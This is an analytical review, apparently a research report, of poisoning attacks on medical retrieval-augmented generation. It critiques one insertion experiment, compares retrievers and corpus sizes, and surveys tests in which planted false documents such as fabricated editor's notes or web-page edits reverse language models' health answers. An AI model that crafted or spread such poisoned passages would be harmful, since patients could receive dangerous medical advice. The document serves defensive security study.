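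The most likely reason is that Xian and colleagues checked the property only on MedQA, which has the longest questions. Adding a few sentences to a 177-token question may barely change its embedding, while the same sentences could largely determine the embedding of a passage that begins with a 17-token question. They report no inner products for inserted passages on the sets with shorter questions, where the failures occurred.

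Some of the geometric figures are also inconsistent. Two embeddings more than 90 degrees apart have a negative inner product, but Xian and colleagues report average angles of 92 to 99 degrees alongside positive average products. They may have dropped the minus signs, in which case the added text lowers the score slightly, which would not change the argument for MedQA. They also give a MedQA question's inner product with itself as 2.95 in the check and 11.6 in the comparison with clean snippets. They may have used different questions, but the fourfold difference matters because the argument depends on the size of this number.

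### Question length and other possible causes

Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* that Contriever produces an embedding by averaging over all the tokens in a text. This suggests a simpler account, in which added text dilutes the question's contribution to the embedding.

The examples of added text are roughly 40 tokens long, so a MedQA-US question would make up about 82% of its passage and a BioASQ question about 30%. If the added text contributes nothing to the score and the question contributes in proportion to its share of the passage, the MedQA-US passage would score 0.82 × 11.6, or about 9.5, against 1.72 for the clean snippets. The BioASQ passage would score 0.30 × 4.4, or about 1.3, against 1.02. MedQA-US passages should therefore outscore the clean snippets almost every time, but many BioASQ passages should score lower than the snippets,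 because the average margin is small and individual questions vary widely.

This explanation fits Contriever's results better than orthogonality does. The success rate falls from 1.00 to 0.82, 0.65 and 0.62 as the average length falls from 177 tokens to 63, 26 and 17. PubMedQA* is the exception, with a rate of 0.82 even though its average of 24 tokens would predict about the same rate as MedMCQA.

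Dilution cannot fully explain the results, however. Contriever encodes the whole text before averaging over its tokens, so the question's tokens do not contribute exactly what they would alone. In the MedQA check, dilution alone should have lowered the score by about 0.5 for the least similar batch of text, if that batch was also 40 tokens long, but the reported change was 0.05. MedCPT and SPECTER do not average over tokens, and both did better on BioASQ's short questions than on MMLU-Med's longer ones.

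Xian and colleagues suggest that PubMedQA has high success rates because its questions are significantly longer than the others. That explanation doesn't fit the PubMedQA* questions, which Xiong and colleagues list at an average of 24 tokens, slightly shorter than MedMCQA's 26. Xian and colleagues repeat the same figures in their own appendix. Searches that included the abstracts from the original PubMedQA would be much longer, which could explain both the remark and the high rates, but Xian and colleagues say that they searched with the questions alone.

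Another explanation is that dense retrievers give higher scores to texts with certain surface features. Fayyaz and colleagues tested this with pairs of general-knowledge documents that differed in one feature at a time, using 250 questions for each feature. Several dense retrievers, including Contriever, gave higher scores to documents that matched the question's words exactly, had relevant words near the beginning, repeated names, or were short. The basic version of Contriever did not score documents that contained the answer above those that only mentioned the subject. When Fayyaz and colleagues combined several of these features in a document without the answer, the retrievers selected the document with the answer less than 10% of the time.

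A passage that opens with the user's question has an exact match in the most favourable position, so these preferences would help it even if its embedding had no special geometry. Both explanations could be true, because the preferences describe which texts score well and the geometry describes how their embeddings produce those scores. Fayyaz and colleagues did not test MedCPT, SPECTER or medical text, so it is unclear how far their results apply here.

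The geometric argument also applies less well to the other two retrievers than to Contriever. It starts from the score of a question with itself, but MedCPT has separate encoders for questions and articles, which can give a question and an identical passage different embeddings. Xian and colleagues write as if there were only one encoder.

If Xian and colleagues ranked SPECTER's results by distance, as MedRAG does, movement at a right angle affects a passage's score, because it takes the passage further from the question. In the two-number example, the shift from (2, 0) to (2, 1) leaves the inner product at 4 but increases the distance from 0 to 1. Xian and colleagues did not report checking the property for SPECTER, which had the highest average success rate of the three.

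The measured rates hold despite the doubts about the cause, because they depend only on whether a passage reached the top 2. The doubts do make it harder to predict results with a different retriever, shorter questions or longer passages. They also matter for the detection method that Xian and colleagues propose, which relies on the same geometry.

### Identical results in two corpora

Success rates for StatPearls and the PubMed sample are identical to two decimal places in 47 of the 75 pairs of results. For MMLU-Med, all five rates with MedCPT and all five with Contriever are the same in both corpora. An inserted passage competes with different passages in each corpus, so its success rate should usually differ at least slightly.

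Five of the matches are unsurprising because Contriever's rate on MedQA-US is 1.0 everywhere. But MedCPT and Contriever have 42 matches out of 50, while SPECTER has only 5 out of 25. If the two corpora just happened to be equally hard to attack, SPECTER should have more matches too.

A copying mistake in the table could explain this, as could the way Xian and colleagues inserted the passages. They do not say whether they inserted them one at a time or all together. If they inserted them all together, a question might have retrieved passages meant for other questions, all ending in the same added text. Those passages would be the same in both corpora, so the failures could be too. This might also explain why some passages failed despite scoring far above the clean snippets, but it is only a guess.

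Either way, the results are weak evidence for Xian and colleagues' conclusion that the vulnerability is consistent across corpora. The comparison between Textbooks and StatPearls is more informative because the figures differ. With MedCPT, the MMLU-Med rate was 0.82 in Textbooks and 0.73 in StatPearls.

### The PubMed sample

Xian and colleagues used about 2 million of MedRAG's 23.9 million PubMed abstracts because of limited computing resources. A smaller collection contains fewer genuine abstracts that could outrank an inserted passage.

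The missing abstracts matter most for PubMedQA*, because a random sample of 2 million would lack the source abstract for about 11 questions in 12. The passages inserted for PubMedQA* were therefore seldom ranked against the strongest genuine match, as they would be in the full corpus. It is unclear how much using the full corpus would change the result, since a passage that repeats the whole question might outrank even the source abstract.

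### The missing lexical retriever

All three retrievers in the experiment are dense. Xian and colleagues say they focused on these because lexical retrievers such as BM25 perform worse in several domains, including healthcare, and they cite Xiong and colleagues' MIRAGE benchmark. But Xiong and colleagues call BM25 a strong retriever. When GPT-3.5 answered MIRAGE questions using text from PubMed, it averaged 69.2% with BM25 and 69.4% with MedCPT. It scored lower with Contriever (68.2%) and SPECTER (64.4%), both of which Xian and colleagues tested.

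These passages would probably have worked at least as well against BM25. They contain every word of the question, which few genuine snippets do, and this should usually outweigh BM25's penalty for their extra length.

Pereira, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning*, found this pattern on general-knowledge questions. They compared BM25 with the dense retriever BGE and with a retriever that follows links between related documents, using 100 pairs of similar questions from HotpotQA and MS MARCO. They varied the other parts of the system to make 432 configurations. The inserted passages repeated the question and gave a false answer in the style of an encyclopedia. Averaged over the other settings, a passage was 4 percentage points less likely to reach the top k with BGE than with BM25, and 17 points less likely with the link-following retriever.

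The gap between BM25 and BGE is small, and Pereira and colleagues chose passages with strong word overlap, which favours BM25. Their results suggest that adding BM25 to the medical experiment would not have made the risk look lower. *The RAG Paradox* (2025), which also used general questions, reports that documents inserted by an attacker with no direct access to the system reached the results of both BM25 and dense retrievers, including Contriever.

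These results cannot be taken as medical figures for BM25, because medical terms are often rare words, which BM25 weights more heavily, and many medical questions are longer than the ones Pereira and colleagues used. Xian and colleagues report no direct result for combining BM25 with MedCPT, which Xiong and colleagues recommend for PubMed.

### What the inserted text contained

Xian and colleagues describe how a retrieved passage could expose personal information, recommend a harmful treatment, or get the model to ignore its safety rules. They measured none of these harms because the experiment did not use a language model to answer the questions.

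The inserted passages contain invented personal details supplied by the attacker. Retrieving them shows that unrelated text can reach the top 2, but not that a system would reveal a real patient's record. An attacker could expose real details this way only by already having them.

Of the five kinds of text, only the invented diagnostic information is medical, and the three kinds of general-knowledge text could not mislead a doctor about a treatment. Xian and colleagues give the same passage about two novelists, word for word, as their example for both Natural Questions and HotpotQA. They probably pasted one example twice by mistake, since SPECTER's results for the two kinds differ by up to 17 points.

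A false claim about the question's subject would probably be retrieved at least as often as this unrelated text, because it would share more of the question's vocabulary and meaning. In that respect, the experiment may understate the success rate. However, a false abstract that could pass a journal's review would rarely repeat a user's whole question, so it would lose part of the advantage that made these passages rank first.

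## How corpus size, retrieval method and number of passages change the risk

A false abstract written to look genuine would compete with real abstracts on more equal terms than the passages in the 225 combinations did, so its chances of being retrieved would depend more on the rest of the corpus and on how the system searches it. A larger corpus generally makes an inserted passage harder to retrieve because it contains more clean snippets that could rank higher. The measured effect is modest, however, and returning more passages for each question can cancel it.

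An inserted passage's share of the corpus hardly matters. One passage would make up about 1 in 126,000 snippets of Textbooks and 1 in 24 million of PubMed, but a retriever ranks snippets rather than drawing them at random, so the passage's chance of being retrieved depends on how many clean snippets outrank it for a particular question. In an early demonstration, *PoisonedRAG* (Zou et al.) inserted five texts per question into a corpus of 2.7 million, and 97% of the targeted general-knowledge questions received the attacker's answer.

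### Counting the rivals

A rival is a clean snippet that outranks the inserted passage for a given question. If each clean snippet has a 1 in 10 million chance of being a rival (a figure chosen only for illustration), the expected number of rivals, λ, is the number of clean snippets divided by 10 million.

The passage reaches the top 2 if it has no rivals or only one. If the snippets are independent of one another, the chance of this is approximately

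P(top 2) = e^(−λ) × (1 + λ)

For PubMed, λ is 2.39 and e^(−λ) is 0.092, so the chance is 0.092 × 3.39, or about 31%. A larger k allows more rivals, which adds terms to the sum.

| Corpus | Snippets | Expected rivals | Top 2 | Top 10 | Top 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbooks | 125,847 | 0.013 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| StatPearls | 301,202 | 0.03 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
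| PubMed | 23.9 million | 2.4 | 31% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| MedCorp | 54.2 million | 5.4 | 3% | 95% | over 99.9% |

In this example, a large corpus gives strong protection if the model receives only two snippets, but almost none if it receives 32, MedRAG's default. The exact figures depend heavily on the invented probability. If each snippet had a 1 in 1 million chance of outranking the passage, about 24 PubMed snippets would do so on average. The passage would then have almost no chance of reaching the top 2, but would still reach the top 32 more than 90% of the time.

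The same formula shows why results from a sample of PubMed may not apply to the whole. In the 2 million abstracts that Xian and colleagues used, the passage would have only 0.2 expected rivals and a 98% chance of reaching the top 2. Their measured success rates averaged 87% in Textbooks and 83% in both StatPearls and the PubMed sample, although the sample is almost seven times as large as StatPearls. The results for those two corpora are identical, with no explanation, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of size.

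### Measurements in larger corpora

*SilentRetrieval* (Qian, 2026) tested the effect of corpus size more directly, using general questions that people had typed into Google. Each question had one adversarial passage, and the corpus grew from 100,000 passages to 21 million, mostly through added samples of Wikipedia. The adversarial passages' share of the corpus fell from 3.45% to 0.016%, while the proportion of them that reached the top 10 results fell only from 86.4% to 74.2%.

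About three-quarters of the passages therefore had fewer than ten texts ranked above them out of 21 million. For those passages, a random text had less than a 1 in 2 million chance of being a rival, so the probability in the worked example is plausible. But Qian tuned the passages with full access to the retriever, Contriever. A false abstract written without that access would probably have more rivals, so a larger corpus would hinder it more.

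The share of questions that received the attacker's answer fell further, from 59.8% to 41.5%. Qian suggests that legitimate text in the results dilutes the influence of a false passage even when the retriever returns it. The tests on corpora of 5 million passages or more used 1,500 of the 3,452 questions, so their margin of error is about 2 points, too small to explain either decline.

### Thinly covered subjects

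The worked example treats every snippet as equally likely to be a rival, but real rivals are usually about the same topic as the false passage. An abstract about knee surgery will almost never outrank a false passage about a heart drug. Suppose that only snippets about the same condition can be rivals, and that each has a 1 in 500 chance of being one. A common condition with 5,000 snippets would have 10 expected rivals, and a false passage about it would reach the top 2 about once in 2,000 attempts. A rare condition with 50 snippets in the same corpus would have 0.1 expected rivals, and a false passage about it would reach the top 2 in 99.5% of attempts.

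Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, provide the best evidence on coverage. They repeated Zou and colleagues' attack on 100 questions from each of five general question sets, then ran it again after adding 5 or 30 correct texts per question to the corpus. The system used Contriever to retrieve five passages per question and GPT-4o-mini, a small 2024 model, to answer. The table gives the percentage of questions for which the system gave the attacker's answer.

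| Question set | Original corpus | 5 correct texts added | 30 correct texts added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 62 | 11 | 3 |
| HotpotQA | 81 | 20 | 5 |
| MS MARCO | 81 | 30 | 8 |
| BoolQ | 65 | 35 | 11 |
| SQuAD | 91 | 21 | 4 |

Clean text on a question's own subject protects it better than a larger amount of mostly unrelated text. Adding five correct texts for each of 100 questions enlarged the Natural Questions corpus by only 0.02%, but cut the adversarial texts' share of the top five results from 96% to 48%. Adding 30 per question cut it to 19%. In Qian's tests, a 210-fold increase in mostly unrelated text lowered retrieval of adversarial texts by 12 percentage points.

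Ordinary literature would probably give less protection than this experiment suggests, because Zhang and colleagues began each correct text with the target question, an advantage that textbook paragraphs and research abstracts lack. The added texts also reduced the success of some attacks less than others. The most persistent attack still succeeded on 20% of Natural Questions and 44% of MS MARCO questions when each had 30 correct texts.

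None of the five sets is specifically medical, but medical corpora cover topics unevenly. A false passage about a rare condition, or about a drug newer than most of the corpus, would compete with few other relevant passages for retrieval.

Developers could therefore improve protection by adding reliable texts on the neglected subjects. Adding a large general source such as Wikipedia is less efficient because little of its text concerns those subjects, and false text could also enter the corpus through it.

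### A test of 432 configurations

Pereira and colleagues varied the settings together to compare their effects. They tested all 432 combinations of two question sets, three retrievers, three values of k, three arrangements of databases, two snippet sizes, two overlaps between snippets and two language models. They then used a regression to estimate how much each setting changed the result on average.

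In Pereira and colleagues' tests, the retriever had the largest effect on whether an inserted passage reached the top k, mainly because the graph retriever, which follows links, did so much better than BM25. The question set had the next largest effect. The rate was 10 percentage points lower for MS MARCO, which consists of web searches, than for HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one document. Raising k from 2 to 3 added 4 points, and raising it from 2 to 5 added 9. Snippet size and overlap made almost no difference, but the tests covered only snippets of 512 and 768 tokens, both much longer than MedCorp's average of 221.

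BM25 did worst, probably because the inserted passages repeated the question's key terms. The graph retriever relies partly on connections between documents, and a newly inserted passage may have few of them.

These averages combine two question sets with very different results. On HotpotQA, all three retrievers often ranked inserted passages in the top k, and almost always did so at the larger values of k. Most of the graph retriever's advantage came from MS MARCO. Question set and retriever had the strongest joint effect on the attack's success, so a retriever that resists insertion on one kind of question may not do so on another.

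The study did not test a medical system, although it mentions health care as a field where false answers could do harm. Its results show which settings are worth testing in a medical system, but the effects could differ considerably in size there, especially since medical questions vary so much in length.

### How many passages to return

Qian's results also show that exposure increases with k, the number of passages retrieved. In a corpus of 361,000 passages, 76.8% of the inserted passages reached the top 5 and 84.6% reached the top 10. All of these tests used a k of 10 or less. MedRAG retrieves 32 snippets by default, so a low-ranked inserted passage has a much better chance of being retrieved, particularly in a large corpus where several clean snippets outrank it.

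A larger k can also bring in more correct text. Zhang and colleagues found that most attacks on the original Natural Questions corpus worked about equally well at every k they tried, because the extra texts were mostly irrelevant. After they added correct texts, a larger k returned more of the adversarial passages but generally did not make attacks more successful. Reducing k therefore lowers exposure but may also remove evidence that contradicts a false passage. This matters less for thinly covered subjects, where there is little such evidence to lose.

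### Copies and clean sources

Pereira and colleagues also tested a system that searches two databases, the second a copy of the first with the same clean texts. When only one of the two contained adversarial passages, the attacker's answer appeared 4 points less often than with a single contaminated database, and the correct answer appeared 6 points more often. The adversarial passages also ranked about 1.7 places lower.

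Putting adversarial passages in both databases reversed these gains, and the attacker's answer appeared about 2 points more often than with the single contaminated database. The balance between false and clean text thus mattered more than the number of databases. The study did not test a real second source, such as StatPearls alongside PubMed, which would add different text instead of duplicates.

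Extra copies of a false passage mostly push good evidence out of the search results. Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, using two small collections. SciFact pairs scientific claims with research abstracts and has about 5,200 documents, while NFCorpus pairs health questions with medical literature and has about 3,600. With BM25 and an embedding method combined, a single inserted document reached the top 10 for every SciFact claim and 89% of the NFCorpus questions. Inserting five documents raised the NFCorpus figure only to 91%, but the share of SciFact claims with at least one relevant document in the top 10 fell from 65% with one inserted document to 55% with five.

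In medicine, a false finding can be repeated in other sources without further work by the person who invented it. If a review article, a StatPearls entry and a Wikipedia page all repeat the result of a fabricated trial, MedCorp could contain four versions of the claim, counting the original report. The different wordings would also help the claim match a wider range of questions.

### Combining retrievers and reranking

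Hybrid retrieval merges a lexical ranking with a dense one, which can keep out a passage that ranks well in only one of them. Under reciprocal rank fusion, a passage that ranks first by embeddings but is missing from the BM25 list falls below a clean snippet that ranks tenth in both. A passage that ranks first in both lists gets the highest possible score, so merging offers no protection against it.

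Thornton (2026), in *Semantic Chameleon*, tested an attack on a corpus of 67,941 posts from a question-and-answer site about computer security. The attack used pairs of documents and succeeded if both reached the top 5 results. It succeeded in 19 of 50 attempts against dense retrieval and in none against hybrid retrieval, which combines embeddings with word matching. When Thornton aimed the documents at both methods, between 20% and 44% of the pairs succeeded against hybrid retrieval, depending on how much weight each method had.

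Thornton concludes that hybrid retrieval still makes attacks significantly harder. The evidence is thin, because the 38% success rate under dense retrieval alone lies within the 20% to 44% range. The later test also used only 25 attempts and a 2,000-document sample, which would have contained fewer competing documents. On a sample of Wikipedia articles, the system retrieved both documents in all 25 attempts with or without BM25.

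Passages that repeat the question rank well with both methods, and hybrid retrieval did little to keep them out of the results in Sung and colleagues' tests. The table shows how often at least one of five inserted documents reached the top 10. Latent semantic analysis is an older way of making embeddings, and BGE-small is a modern dense retriever.

| Retriever | SciFact | NFCorpus |
|---|---|---|
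| BM25 | 100% | 88% |
| Latent semantic analysis | 100% | 82% |
| BM25 and latent semantic analysis combined | 100% | 91% |
| BGE-small | 100% | 99% |

On NFCorpus, the modern dense retriever was more exposed than BM25, the reverse of Pereira and colleagues' result. NFCorpus questions have only about 2.5 useful words on average, so under BM25 many genuine documents probably match them as well as the inserted ones do. No retriever in these studies is reliably safer than the others.

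Sung and colleagues also tested documents that contained only part of the question. For 162 long SciFact claims, documents with two randomly chosen words from the claim, about a fifth of the useful ones, reached the top 10 in 39.5% of cases. With four words, they did so in 89.5%. An attacker may therefore need to guess only the subject of a question, at least in a collection this small. In all of PubMed, far more abstracts would share the same two or four words, and this competition would probably lower the rank of a partial match more than that of a copy of the whole question.

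The formula for comparing embeddings also has some effect on the risk. Zhang and colleagues found attacks more successful when the retriever used the inner product than when it used cosine similarity, which ignores the embeddings' length and compares only their direction. The difference was greatest for attackers with access to the retriever's parameters. MedRAG uses the inner product with both Contriever and MedCPT.

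In Qian's tests, reranking reduced the share of inserted passages in the top 10 somewhat more than hybrid retrieval did. The share was 84.6% with dense retrieval alone, 79.2% with hybrid retrieval, 73.2% with dense retrieval and a small reranker, and 67.3% with hybrid retrieval and the small reranker. Larger rerankers reduced it to about 68% with dense retrieval. When Qian adapted the passages to the small reranker, the share rose to 79.4% with dense retrieval and 71.6% with hybrid retrieval.

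### Systems that search repeatedly

Many newer systems let the model run several searches before it answers, and each search is another chance to retrieve a false passage. If each search had a 10% chance of returning it and the searches were independent, ten searches would have a 65% chance of returning it at least once. Searches about one question tend to return similar results, so the real increase would be smaller. Repeated searches can also turn up text that contradicts the false passage.

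The model usually writes these searches in its own words, which can weaken attacks that use a passage prepared for a particular question. Zhang and colleagues found attacks less effective in conversations where the system rewrote each question before searching. Passages made for a single search still worked in many of the more complex designs they tested. One exception was FLARE, which searches only when the model seems to need information and so retrieves less text overall.

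Research on deep-research agents, which run many web searches and write a report, suggests that rank and repetition matter less when a model can keep searching. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, created 5,933 misleading documents and found that a document's search rank had limited influence on whether the report adopted its false conclusion. Adding misleading documents beyond the first also had little effect. *DRNOISE* (2026) likewise reports that one plausible document could mislead agents on tasks they had previously solved, even when the records they could search contained the right answer.

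More searching does not guarantee safety when much of the available text is false. *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (2026) tested ten models at three levels of contamination, and their average scores fell from the first level to the third. Instructions meant to make the models more careful did not prevent the decline.

Attackers may also not need to predict a question when they target agents that search the open web. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) found that agents' reports on many common topics, including medical ones, repeatedly drew on the same user-written pages from sites such as Reddit and Wikipedia. A short addition to one of those pages could influence answers to many differently worded questions. They tested attacks on subjects such as investments, antivirus software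 and restaurants, so it is still unknown how often this would work for medical advice.

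## What a retrieved false passage does to the answer

Xian and colleagues counted how often an inserted passage reached the top 2 results, but they did not test how a language model would answer the questions. Several other groups skipped the search and gave a model a health question together with false text to see how it answered. Their results help estimate P(answer changed, given retrieval), the last of the three factors in the probability of harm. A single false document can reverse almost every answer when it is the only document the model is given, but far fewer when most of the other text is correct.

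### One document at a time

Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, asked six models 49 health questions from the Health Misinformation Tracks of TREC, a long-running series of tests for search systems. Twenty-two questions, from the 2020 track, are about COVID-19. The other 27, from the 2021 track, are about treatments in general, including home remedies such as duct tape for warts. Each question has an accepted answer on whether the treatment helps.

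TREC's assessors had already judged web pages for each question. A helpful page is credible and agrees with the medical consensus, while a harmful page contradicts it. Amirshahi and colleagues also used adversarial documents that some of the team had made with language models for an earlier paper. Some of these documents are reworded harmful pages, and others are helpful pages with the facts reversed. For the most effective type, which they call Liar documents, a model wrote new text to support the wrong answer.

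In the main test, the model received a question and one document. Another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, then classified whether the answer took the accepted side. GPT-4o-mini repeated the classification and agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.90 on the COVID-19 questions and 0.82 on the others (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance).

The table shows the percentage of GPT-5's answers that took the accepted side when the question was neutrally worded.

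| Document given to GPT-5 | General health | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6 | 86.3 |
| Helpful web page | 98.7 | 94.8 |
| Harmful web page | 43.4 | 80.2 |
| Harmful page reworded by a model (two types) | 55.9 and 57.7 | 90.7 and 85.5 |
| Helpful page with facts reversed | 37.1 | 82.9 |
| Liar document | 2.6 | 31.1 |

Guessing between two answers would score about 50%, so 2.6% means that GPT-5 adopted the document's position almost every time. It did so on questions that it could mostly answer from memory. A rough lower limit for the share of correct answers that the Liar documents reversed is

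(81.6 − 2.6) / 81.6 ≈ 0.97

The same calculation gives 0.47 for the harmful web pages and 0.64 for Liar documents about COVID-19. Both figures are estimates of the probability that a retrieved false document changes the answer of a model that reads only that document and would otherwise have been right.

The other five models did no better on the general questions, scoring from 0.4% (Llama-3 8B) to 4.4% (GPT-4.1) with a Liar document. Without a document, GPT-4.1 scored 88.9%, the highest of the six, so knowing the answer gave it little protection.

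All six models resisted false text about COVID-19 better than false text about other subjects. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that developers trained the models more heavily against misinformation about the pandemic because it had received so much public attention. The harmful pages about COVID-19 may also be less persuasive, since they are news stories from the pandemic's early months, but this would not explain the gap for the Liar documents, which a model wrote in the same way for both sets. If the training explanation is right, models may be least resistant to false text on the many subjects in a medical corpus that few people discuss.

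The reworded pages did less damage than the harmful pages they came from. Part of the difference could come from the averaging, because questions with many helpful pages count for more in the results for adversarial documents than in those for harmful pages. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that reworded pages are less persuasive than Liar documents because they inherit the limitations of the harmful pages, but that would not explain why the reworded pages did less damage than the harmful pages.

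The results have several limits. The texts are web pages or imitations of them, not passages from PubMed or a textbook. The researchers put each document straight into the prompt, so the scores don't reflect whether a retriever would have found it. The classification is also based only on which side an answer took, so an answer that correctly recommended a drug but gave a dangerous dose would count as correct.

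The number of questions is small as well. GPT-5's 81.6% accuracy without a document corresponds to 22 of 27 questions, with a 95% confidence interval from 67% to 96%. The intervals for the other rows are much narrower because they are calculated as if each of the 175 or 229 documents were a separate trial, although each question has six to nine documents on average. Even so, a fall from 22 correct answers in 27 to 6 in 229 is far too large to be due to chance.

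### How the user words the question

People often reveal what they already believe when they ask about a treatment. Amirshahi and colleagues therefore wrote two more versions of each question, one that assumes the correct answer and one that assumes the wrong one. When the treatment works, the user in the first version mentions a doctor's recommendation and asks how the treatment works, and the user in the second expresses disbelief and asks the model to agree. When the treatment doesn't work, the wordings are swapped.

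The next table gives GPT-4.1's scores on the general questions, in percent.

| Document | Question assumes the correct answer | Neutral | Question assumes the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5 | 88.9 | 66.7 |
| Helpful web page | 97.4 | 98.2 | 93.0 |
| Harmful web page | 50.9 | 37.7 | 32.6 |
| Liar document | 1.7 | 4.4 | 1.7 |

Without a document, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell by 22 percentage points when the question assumed the wrong answer. A helpful page more than offset this drop, so retrieval can benefit patients who have picked up a false belief. A harmful page made the drop larger. With a Liar document, the question's wording made no difference because almost every answer was already wrong.

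Models tend to score highest when a question assumes the correct answer, lower when it is neutral, and lowest when it assumes a wrong answer. This tendency is strongest when the model has no document. Amirshahi and colleagues state that the order holds across models and question sets, but their tables contain exceptions. Given a reworded harmful page on a general question, Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 61% when the question assumed the wrong answer and 58% when it assumed the correct one. With a helpful page about COVID-19, GPT-5 scored 96% with the wrong assumption and 86% with the correct one.

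It is also hard to tell which part of the wording matters, because the two versions differ in what they assume, whether they cite a doctor, and whether they ask for agreement. A model that simply deferred to doctors would do well on questions about effective treatments and badly on the rest, and the combined score would not show this.

### False and correct text together

A retriever normally returns several passages, so the prompt may contain both a false claim and evidence against it. Amirshahi and colleagues tested such mixtures only on GPT-4.1. In one test, they paired a helpful document with a harmful or adversarial one. In another, they gave the model ten passages of up to 512 words, eight of one kind and two of the other.

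These are the percentages of accepted answers for general questions that assumed the correct answer, with Liar documents as the false text.

| Text given to GPT-4.1 | Accepted answers |
|---|---|
| None | 92.5 |
| One Liar document | 1.7 |
| One Liar document and one helpful document | 39.1 to 45.0 |
| Eight Liar passages and two helpful ones | 4.35 |
| Two Liar passages and eight helpful ones | 100 |

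Eight helpful passages removed the effect of two false ones, and did the same for every other type of adversarial text when the question was neutral or assumed the correct answer. Adding one helpful document to one Liar document raised the score by about 40 points, but GPT-4.1 would still have done far better with no documents.

The order of the two documents mattered little. GPT-4.1 scored 39.1% when the helpful document came first and 45.0% when it came second, with overlapping confidence intervals. Order could have affected the results of the ten-passage test, because the majority passages always came first.

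Mixtures did less damage on COVID-19 questions. When eight of the ten passages were reworded harmful pages, GPT-4.1 gave the accepted answer to 88% or 94% of the questions, depending on the type of rewording. With eight Liar passages, it gave the accepted answer to 25%. The percentages in the ten-passage tests match fractions of 16 COVID-19 questions and 23 general ones, not the full 22 and 27. One question is therefore worth about 6 points in the COVID-19 set and 4 in the general set, where it accounts for the 4.35% in the table.

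In a further test, a reranker chose the ten passages from all the documents. About 93% of the chosen passages were adversarial, and GPT-4.1 answered 13% of the neutral general questions correctly. Amirshahi and colleagues conclude that retrieval is the main weakness of such systems. However, their collection exaggerates the problem because it held six adversarial documents for every helpful one. More than three-quarters of all its documents were adversarial, a share that no real medical corpus is likely to approach.

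The result with eight helpful passages may be too favourable in a different way, because each passage came from a page that assessors had chosen for answering the question correctly. In Kim and colleagues' search of a large medical corpus, most retrieved passages were irrelevant, and nearly a third of the questions had no relevant passage. For those questions, an adversarial passage could be the only retrieved text that addresses what the user asked. This would resemble the single-document test with irrelevant passages added.

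A related experiment suggests that a small share of wrong text does limited harm. Li, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking retrieval-augmented large language models in biomedical NLP*, gave models retrieved examples of tasks such as sorting medical text into categories, but replaced some of the examples' labels with wrong ones. On BioNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one biomedical statement follows from another, the score was 91 with correct labels, 88 with 20% of them wrong and 60 with 80% wrong. Without any examples, it was 63.

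The effect varied widely from task to task. On a set of records about patients' social circumstances, the score fell from 81 with correct labels to 0 when all the labels were wrong, while on two other classification tasks it hardly changed. A wrong label is a much simpler error than a false clinical claim, so Li and colleagues' results are only indirect evidence about medical answers. Their main finding does agree with GPT-4.1's results, in that the balance of true and false material in the retrieved text matters more than whether it contains anything false.

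### False updates to research evidence

*MPIB*, the Medical Prompt Injection Benchmark (Lee, Jang and Choi, 2026), uses material closer to what a medical corpus contains. Of its 9,697 cases, 582 place a false document among retrieved evidence. To make these cases, Lee and colleagues turned PubMedQA questions into decisions, such as whether clinicians should routinely use the treatment in a study, and gave the model the genuine evidence together with a false update.

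In one case, the genuine study found that home visits and phone calls helped tuberculosis patients keep to their treatment. The update, written as an editor's note, advises clinicians against both. A small model, Qwen-2.5-7B, repeated that advice, while the larger Qwen-2.5-72B flagged the contradiction between the note and the study. Other updates overstate weak evidence, leave out a warning or present old advice as new.

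Lee and colleagues wanted to separate dangerous answers from merely misleading ones, so they graded each answer from 0 (safe and correct) to 4 (catastrophic). Grade 2 means that the answer could mislead, and grade 3 that it could cause serious harm. Their main measure, the Clinical Harm Event Rate, is

CHER₃ = (answers graded 3 or 4) / (all adversarial cases)

They also report the share of answers graded 2 or higher, which for Qwen-2.5-72B was 34 of the 64 test cases with false retrieved text, or 53.1%. Five of the 64 received a grade of 3 or 4, which gives a CHER₃ of 7.8%, and another 29 received a grade of 2.

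The table shows both measures for all 16 models without any added safeguard. Qwen-2.5-72B again graded the answers. When its grade was in an unreadable format, Lee and colleagues counted the answer as harmful. The last column shows CHER₃ without this rule, where they report it.

| Model | CHER₃ (%) | Graded 2 or higher (%) | CHER₃ without unreadable grades (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0 | 40.6 | |
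| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0 | 54.7 | |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 4.7 | 53.1 | |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 12.5 | 60.9 | 12.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 1.6 | 59.4 | 1.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 7.8 | 53.1 | 7.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.3 | 57.8 | 20.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 37.5 | 59.4 | 34.4 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 9.4 | 64.1 | 9.4 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 15.6 | 71.9 | 14.1 |
| MedGemma-4B | 21.9 | 64.1 | 21.9 |
| MedGemma-27B | 26.6 | 56.2 | 3.1 |
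| Meditron-7B | 54.7 | 82.8 | 54.7 |
| Meditron-70B | 53.1 | 81.2 | 45.3 |
| MMed-Llama-3-8B | 64.1 | 92.2 | 21.9 |
| BioMistral-7B | 39.1 | 59.4 | 34.4 |

For every model except GPT-5.5, more than half of the answers could have misled a reader, even though the model was also given the genuine evidence. Serious harm was much rarer for most models, probably partly because of the choice of questions. Nearly all the cases with false retrieved text are about research evidence and guidelines, and none come from the benchmark's medication or emergency questions, where a wrong answer can do immediate damage.

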